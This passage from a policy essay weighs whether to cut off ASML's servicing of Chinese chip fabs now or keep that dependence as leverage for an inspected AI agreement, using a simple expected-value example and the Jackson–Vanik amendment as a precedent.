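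Equal inspection would be easier to achieve than equal punishment. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could admit the same inspectors as SMIC and report exposure counts in the same way. If inspectors found TSMC making too many AI chips and nobody would cut off its servicing and parts, China could stop observing its own limit. This remedy is crude, but arms-control treaties between rivals have usually relied on it. The possibility of China doing so would also give the United States a reason to keep TSMC's customers within the limit, even if it never expected ASML's engineers to leave Taiwan.

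### Use the dependence now, or keep it for an agreement?

Those who want to cut off service immediately argue that each year of servicing gives China more AI chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute report, China's immersion scanners "could remain operational indefinitely" if ASML keeps maintaining them, which would undermine every other restriction. IO+ says yields in Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without this maintenance, but doesn't explain where the estimate comes from.

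Waiting is also risky, because China is working to end its dependence whether or not anyone exploits it. "Beijing will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry," said John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, in remarks quoted by IO+. If he is right, governments that save their leverage for a later agreement may no longer have it when they need it.

The best argument for waiting comes from Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, who warns that a cut-off would permanently end the West's influence. IO+ adds that chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. They would have less reason to hold back if ASML had already left. Governments that allow servicing to continue can still stop it later, but they may not be able to restore chipmakers' dependence on ASML after stopping it.

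Fouquet and the Dutch government want service to continue for reasons unrelated to an AI agreement. Continuing it for the sake of such an agreement makes sense only if the agreement comes while Chinese fabs still need foreign vendors. UBS forecasts that China will mass-produce immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031, which suggests that little time may remain.

An example with invented values shows how much depends on this. Suppose cutting off service now is worth 10 points to a government that wants to restrain AI development. Cutting it off in 2029 would be worth only 4, because China would be better prepared, while having the dependence available for an agreement would be worth 30. If p is the chance of an agreement in time, and the government would otherwise cut off service in 2029, waiting is better when

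30p + 4(1 − p) > 10

which means that p must be above 23 per cent. But if inspectors could do most of the work anyway, servicing might add only 12 points to an agreement. The chance would then have to be above 75 per cent. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much servicing would add to inspection, as well as on the odds of a deal.

Governments could also let vendors keep servicing existing machines but block new machines and upgrades. This would slow expansion, which a cut-off seems to do best, and keep vendors' engineers in the fabs. It would still cost ASML most of its Chinese income, so the Dutch government would probably resist it almost as strongly as the MATCH Act. CXMT and YMTC could keep installing their stockpiled machines for up to three years, and China would have nearly as much reason to build its own machines.

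According to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration is already trying to reach an agreement with Xi Jinping on AI, and the MATCH Act would limit what it could offer. ChinaTalk says this could help a president, who could blame Congress and avoid some of China's anger. It cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. ChinaTalk says the amendment caused little trouble because it came from Congress, but the Soviet Union responded by abandoning its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975.

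Unlike the MATCH Act, Jackson–Vanik let the president waive its restriction if that would encourage freer emigration, and presidents used this power to give China normal trade terms for about two decades. Congress could add a similar waiver to the MATCH Act for countries that admit inspectors to their fabs. A president could then offer to restore servicing as part of an agreement, although Chinese fabs might no longer want it much after several years without it.
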